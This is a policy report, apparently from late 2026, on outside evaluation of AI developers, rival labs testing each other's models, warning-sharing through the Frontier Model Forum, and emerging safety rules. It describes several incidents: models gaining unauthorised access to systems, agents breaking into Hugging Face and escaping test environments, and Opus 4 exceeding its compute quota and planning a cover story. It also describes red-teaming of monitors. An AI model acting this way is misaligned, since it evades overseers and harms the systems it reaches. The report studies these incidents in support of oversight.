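| The model's internals | Does its internal activity reveal something missing from its answers? | Whether the company acts on the finding | Work at OpenAI by Goodfire, an interpretability company |
| Confidential documents and records | Does the company's evidence support its claims? | Facts the company itself has missed | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |

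More of one kind of access can't replace another. An evaluator with unlimited use of ChatGPT would learn nothing about whether OpenAI's monitors can catch an agent misbehaving inside the company, because finding that out requires attacking the monitors. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety research group, tested OpenAI's monitors this way for three weeks in July and August 2026 and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not checked this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). A METR employee had done a similar three-week test at Anthropic in the spring and also found new weaknesses.

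The amount of material evaluators can review also matters. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, an evaluator who read 10,000 of them at random would have had about a 20% chance of finding any of the incidents.

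Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's own search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The European Union's code of practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, so each evaluator has to negotiate access.

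### From selection to publication

The nonprofit Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in November 2026, before starting a six-week study of the company's alignment tests. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, shows how much of such an engagement the developer controls.

OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. The team can use a few models, read their raw reasoning, and examine selected tests, many old transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety case. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

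Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It also gives the committee an unredacted copy.

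Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish results about such models. This is a serious gap because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released yet, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Together they will spend roughly 500 working days there, compared with 18 for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, whether in training, in tests or in internal use.

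OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo considers this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

These arrangements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman said in September he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat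 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this plausible and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but still calls the programme a retreat from Altman's stronger pledge.

### METR, the government institutes and shared standards

METR's terms have varied between engagements. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could read the models' reasoning and see non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents (METR, 2026). It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

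AISI and CAISI are government bodies, so they don't need a developer's money, but they do need its cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, explains that the company's agreements with them are voluntary. A government can also act on a finding in ways that a nonprofit can't, as the US government did when it restricted Fable 5 in June.

AISI has shown that it will publish findings a developer won't like. On 4 August, it published its report on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 9 of 43 runs of a cyber test. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. Because the incident happened in AISI's own test, AISI was also reporting partly on its own conduct.

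Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it worked under, so readers should be able to see where OpenAI's terms fell short. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This would make a vague claim harder to defend, because the developer would have to say what evidence would count against it.

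OpenAI also has written rules, and in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* it says it wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they brought out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These requirements are sensible, and an evaluator could meet all of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if evaluators find a hole in a filter that criminals could exploit, but much less sense if they find a company's safety argument unconvincing, because nobody can use that finding in an attack.

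### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Section 3.6 of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how outsiders should review these reports. The company calls this an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

A full review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of any report. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

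When a full review does take place, the terms are good. Reviewers get the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

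The Trust must approve the reviewers. The reviewing organisation and the people doing the review may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and success "depend entirely" on it and similar companies. Read literally, this rule would allow an evaluator that gets 90% of its income from AI companies.

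Anthropic may also give different sections to different reviewers. This lets biologists review the sections on biology, but only one outside organisation might read the full evidence on a given risk.

### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The report rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the first, according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

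In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other safeguards would probably help in most of the cases it considers.

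METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". METR had more information for some earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it also had internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

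Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July had been low. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Reassurance based on limited abilities may not apply to newer models, and METR had published an evaluation of one, Claude Opus 5.5, four weeks before the review appeared.

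The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk if there had been one. Not detecting a higher risk is weak evidence that it is absent if nobody knows whether the methods would detect it. Anthropic concedes part of this by listing, among the report's limitations, the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that they recognise tests more often.

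The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all 186 public pages would therefore probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This is a strong argument for outside review, since the public could not have corrected the mistake without the missing examples.

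The terms were weaker than those in section 3.6. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions the same. Still, even an unused veto weakens every review it covers, because the public might never hear of a review that the company blocked.

### More access, more redactions

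Anthropic changed its terms on 15 October, after Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the old ones. It gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. It also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the new terms.

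METR published the first results on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

The companion study had a different weakness from the October review. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind them, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, and notes that some of the redactions are hard even to describe.

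The November team saw far more evidence than the October reviewers but had to withhold most of the best evidence. Much of what was redacted also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models, but it would be better if a second evaluator could also examine the same evidence.

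Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair. If the evidence showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But publishing it would also help Anthropic's competitors, so an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided a particular redaction.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

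The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

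According to a 22 October Wall Street Journal report relayed by EconoTimes, OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved app but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages make it harder for an employer to check what someone shared, but they aren't evidence that anyone shared a secret.

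OpenAI has not publicly described the information involved or what the researchers did with it, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but three people whose work involved outside safety groups thought they were doing their jobs. If the researchers are right, the policies were unclear to the staff who most needed to understand them. Even if OpenAI is right, its other employees still can't tell from its public statement what was allowed.

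Evaluators often don't know what to ask for until someone inside the company tells them it exists, and an employee who fears dismissal may answer only the question asked or refer it to a lawyer. The researchers wrote that they feared that what the company had said about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Five weeks later, OpenAI published protocols for its new evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The confirmation rule that Apollo describes may make it easier for staff to speak, since a stray remark won't appear in a report. The rule also lets OpenAI keep a true but embarrassing remark out of the report unless the evaluator can find the same fact elsewhere.

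### Who pays, who can refuse, and what follows bad news

Funding is the least worrying part of the present arrangements for outside evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies have also given it access and tokens, according to METR, but losing those would hurt its research more than its ability to pay staff. Goodfire is a harder case because its main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

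Access gives companies more power over evaluators than money does. Every engagement described here depends on the developer's consent. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the follow-up. This gives Transluce an incentive to soften its findings, though nothing suggests that it will. Publishing what OpenAI refuses is only a partial remedy, because OpenAI could also decline a second round.

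Companies have good reasons for some of their caution. Attackers stole a METR key for using public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held confidential training methods from four rival developers would be an attractive target. This is one argument for making evaluators work on each developer's premises and machines.

Anthropic and OpenAI both remained open to outside review after unfavourable findings from METR. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR published this original review alongside an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access that autumn. OpenAI preliminarily agreed to a second test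 of its monitors after METR found holes in them.

AISI's report on Mythos 5 led to a public disagreement with Anthropic. In October, the two published separate investigations on the same day. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The disagreement is useful because readers can compare the two arguments. AISI could make its own case because it had run the test itself and held its own records.

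An unfavourable outside review still doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and outside reviewers may not receive it until a week after that. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Until then, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw will usually be criticising a decision already made.

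## What rival developers share with each other

A rival developer can examine a model with tests that nobody else has, run by people who have trained similar models. It also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results at the same time in August.

### The 2025 exchange of tests

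OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. OpenAI accessed Claude through a public API, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. The companies tested how models tend to behave in difficult situations, not how much they could help someone make a weapon, so the results could not show whether a model was close to a capability threshold.

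The table shows what OpenAI (2025) found.

| Behaviour | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the developer's instructions above the user's | Users try to extract a secret password or talk the model out of a rule | Both Claude models and o3 protected the password every time; Claude was slightly better than o3 at keeping to rules |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored a little higher than Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
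| Not inventing facts | Factual questions without web access | Claude refused as many as 70% of questions; o3 answered far more, both correctly and incorrectly |
| Not scheming | 13 simulated jobs that tempt the model to cheat or lie, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the two companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

Claude scored lower than OpenAI's two reasoning models on the jailbreak tests, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a user wanted to disguise discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 suggested lawful ways to screen applicants and reminded the user what fair-housing law requires, but the grader counted this as a successful attack.

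Claude was vulnerable to forbidden questions reworded as questions about the past. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes answered them too, and explained in detail how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors.

Other tests may have made Claude look better than it is. OpenAI's testers found many of the attacks by probing particular OpenAI models, then replayed the same conversations to Claude. They also developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Attacks written for Claude might have worked better. One hundred runs can also miss rare behaviour. A model that cheats in 2% of runs has about a 13% chance of never cheating in 100 runs.

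One of the more useful findings was that a monitor looking for open talk of deception would catch o3 more easily than Opus 4. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this plainly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying while it deceived people. In one scenario, Opus 4 used a loophole to get more computing power than its quota allowed, then planned an explanation that would avoid admitting this.

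Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models and considered o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The other three models were more willing to go along with misuse. For example, they gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking, because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. The exercise was better suited to finding problems a company hadn't thought to look for. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in unusual situations, such as ones that might lead a model to become a whistleblower. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that one team can't think of every useful scenario because there are too many possible ones.

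The findings came too late to affect the release of any of these models. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the results. The two companies were also in a dispute. Earlier that month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

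### The second round that fell through

The companies came close to repeating the exercise in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

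*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. The article relies on a podcast's account of the coverage. Elon Musk has since proposed something similar, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

Even if the companies had signed, each would have seen less of the other's models than METR did, which had already examined internal models at both. A developer has good reason to show an unreleased model to a nonprofit before showing it to a rival, since the rival would learn how far ahead the developer is and might copy its methods.

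The companies could exchange tests instead of access to models. Anthropic could give OpenAI a set of scenarios to run on OpenAI's next model before release, and OpenAI could do the same for Anthropic. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model. But each company would be evaluating its own model, and could train that model to pass the scenarios it received.

Ehsan also objects that two dominant companies certifying each other could make it harder for smaller developers to compete without making anyone much safer. This would be a serious problem if customers or regulators began to require a rival's approval. The objection is weaker for an exchange like the one in 2025, which produced two public reports and no certificates.

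### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Rival developers can share a warning much more easily than a model. If a researcher at Google finds a prompt that gets Gemini to explain how to grow a pathogen, the same prompt may work on Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI could start blocking it as soon as they heard about it.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share warnings of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The agreement is voluntary and limited to members. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three categories of information in the table below. The last two columns are illustrations.

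| Category | What it covers | Possible warning | Why a company might stay quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data | A wording that gets past a biology filter | It shows that the company's own filter failed |
| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Internet addresses used by a group trying to steal weights | It suggests that the company's security is under strain |
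| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, hacking or autonomous action | A model in training can break into well-defended networks | It tells rivals how advanced the next model is |

Before the agreement, the forum tested the idea by briefing members on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. This was a cautious start, because the companies were making much of that information public anyway.

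In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that an honest researcher or an attacker might ask. The forum's *Progress Update* adds that the forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

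The forum did not report how many warnings members had exchanged, or describe any case where a warning led a company to fix something. The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it sets deadlines, whether a company can exclude a particular rival, or what happens to a member that receives warnings but sends none.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the forum could publish the number of warnings in each category and the typical delay between discovering a problem and reporting it without helping anyone attack a model.

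The three categories cover attackers, dangerous abilities and flaws in models, but many of the lessons from the Hugging Face incident were about how OpenAI ran its tests and how its staff responded to an early alert. "Capabilities of concern" might cover the agents' hacking, but the staff's mistakes have no obvious place in the agreement. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got out of test environments, so at least three members could have learned from one another.

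Whether they did so through the forum is unknown. The latest progress update listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* is from February, five months before the break-in. OpenAI did publish a technical report on 26 August that any developer could use to check its own systems. That was 38 days after OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the break-in, a long time if rivals were running similar tests and had heard nothing privately.

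### Catching companies that copy models

The best-documented use of the forum is countering adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies can do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when someone uses it to copy another company's model in violation of that company's terms of service.

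By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Sharing information helps because a copier can spread its questions over many accounts and several companies. An account that sends 5,000 questions a day might look like a busy customer, but if three companies each find dozens of such accounts run by the same group, the activity looks much more like an attempt to build a training set.

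Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the American companies worry the copies could threaten national security. This is plausible because a student model can pick up its teacher's abilities without the classifiers and account monitoring applied to the teacher. Copying could also shorten defenders' head start. If open-weight models are nine months behind the best closed ones and copying cuts this to six, a hospital has three fewer months to fix its systems before attackers can download a comparable model.

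But the commercial motive is at least as strong. Someone who copies a model's answers to ordinary coding questions takes business from its developer without getting any closer to building a weapon. Bloomberg says the companies look for distillation that breaks their terms of service, which protect revenue as well as safety. If safety were the main concern, they would have most reason to look for accounts trying to extract knowledge of biology or hacking.

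Distillation also does not clearly fall within the March 2025 agreement, which the forum described as "narrowly scoped" to risks to national security and public safety. Someone distilling a model may use ordinary paid accounts, without breaking into the model or altering it. The companies may have interpreted "threats" broadly or made a separate arrangement.

The cooperation on distillation shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information quickly when they all benefit. A company that reports someone copying its model risks very little and protects its sales. The cooperation does not show that rivals will share warnings that embarrass the sender, such as a jailbreak report, which reveals a weakness in the company's own product.

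Efforts to stop copying can also hinder safety testing, because a rival testing a model may send it thousands of difficult questions and save the answers, much as a rival copying it would. Ehsan names this kind of copying, called distillation, as one obstacle to cross-testing. The proposed promise not to keep data would have helped with this problem.

### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated on a more dangerous discovery in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies explained that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

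Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish the details. Here there was no single maker to tell, because banks, phone companies and governments may all rely on the same mathematics, and each would have to replace it in its own systems. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

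On 2 December, before the companies had spoken publicly, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports. Both assessments could be true if the weaknesses matter mainly for secrets that a well-funded government would spend heavily to read, but neither company has explained the difference.

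The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did disclose that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption intended to withstand quantum computers. They also announced several changes of their own:

- They will move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and finish critical systems earlier.
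- They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They are strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal models so that the models do not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two attacks it had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic therefore seems to follow a sensible rule of publishing attacks when nobody depends on the broken algorithm and withholding them when people do.

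Without the names, however, a hospital that uses four kinds of encryption can't tell which to replace first, and Bitcoin owners can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their money. Outsiders also have to trust the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) takes this assurance as a strong sign that a "cryptography apocalypse is not imminent", but the assurance comes from the two companies that made the discoveries.

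The methods may not stay secret for long either. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could do the same, especially now that it knows there is something to find. The companies acknowledge that labs outside the United States are doing this research too. Moving quickly to the new standards is therefore more important than keeping the methods hidden indefinitely.

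Anthropic and OpenAI clearly coordinated what they told the public, but they did not say whether they had shown each other their methods. They also did not say whether other developers know enough to stop their models from finding the same weaknesses, which matters because a safeguard in Claude and ChatGPT will do little if an attacker can use another model.

### Why companies keep quiet about incidents

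Developers limit what they tell rivals about accidents partly to protect trade secrets. A useful account of an accident may describe how a company trains its models, what tools its agents have and how its monitors work. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear exposing such secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026). They have even more reason to withhold these details from direct competitors.

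Liability also affects how companies handle warnings from rivals. If Google warned OpenAI about a flaw and OpenAI released the model anyway, a victim's lawyer could use the warning as proof that OpenAI knew. Musk has argued that "the liability in that case would be enormous", Ehsan reports. A company can reduce this risk by fixing the flaw, but also by arranging not to receive warnings.

Incidents also damage a company's reputation. In August, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the recent breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. Those curbs could affect every developer, so companies share an interest in preventing one another's accidents, even if they would rather not discuss their own.

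This shared interest isn't enough. Suppose a warning costs the company that sends it $10 million in embarrassment and legal risk, and saves each of its four rivals $5 million. The five companies together gain $10 million, but the sender loses $10 million. If all five send one warning, each loses $10 million and saves $20 million. A company that receives warnings but sends none does even better, and outsiders would find it hard to spot under an unpublished voluntary agreement.

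In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, announced that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). To make people less afraid to report problems, the United States lets pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

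Cybersecurity has similar arrangements. Banks, for example, exchange warnings through a shared centre. A US law passed in 2015 protected companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, but it couldn't protect a company that ignored a warning.

In aviation, a near miss can lead to a report that other operators learn from. AI developers could start a similar system with near misses such as the alert about agents moving through OpenAI's network two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers could have used a report of that alert to check whether their own agents were doing the same thing.

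The Frontier Model Forum, which plays no part in compulsory reporting, wants to keep sharing lessons with rivals separate from notifying regulators. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the forum warns against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. This is reasonable, because a company might stop warning its rivals if each warning also started an official investigation. But the separation means a government could remain unaware of a serious problem that every large developer knows about.

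Removing names from incident reports would work less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies could have had hundreds of agents escape from a cybersecurity test. Protection from penalties would therefore matter more than anonymity.

Aviation's system also accepts reports from individuals, while the forum's agreement is between companies. An engineer who thinks their employer is hiding a near miss would have to persuade the employer to report it or risk contacting a rival directly. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October makes contacting a rival look more dangerous, because one of them had been working with other developers on safety.

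## Turning separate company policies into common rules

A company that receives a warning from a rival doesn't have to act on it. A practice becomes a common rule only when someone writes it down, decides which companies it covers, checks that they follow it and imposes consequences on those that don't. The table compares the main attempts to do this.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Companies covered | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
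|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The White House and the companies | The six that signed | Each company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board | None set |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create | Undecided | Accredited auditors, and possibly the body itself | Not set out |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature picks the topics, and each company writes its own framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
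| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU sets the duties, independent experts drafted the code, and each company writes its own framework | Generally, providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What experts wanted in 2023

Disagreement about good practice is not the main obstacle to common rules. In spring 2023, before any company had a safety framework, Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to assess 50 practices that leading developers might adopt, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports that respondents on average agreed with all 50. Five practices each had the support of all but one respondent (98%).

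| Practice with 98% support in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks before release | Standard among companies with frameworks, and a legal duty for the largest |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Common, though companies choose the tests and the effort |
| Audits of models by third parties | Partly adopted; evaluators still need the developer's consent |
| Safety restrictions on how people use a model | Common for hosted models, but users can remove them from open-weight ones |
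| Red-teaming | Common, including by outsiders |

The researchers chose whom to invite, and people who thought the dangers were exaggerated may have been less likely to reply. Respondents could also easily agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities because nobody had specified how thorough the tests must be. Support was weaker for telling other developers before releasing a powerful model and for letting rivals scrutinise one another's work, and both practices are still rare.

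The 50 practices also included an internal audit team and a board risk committee. Three years later, an agreement at the White House included measures similar to both.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

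1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

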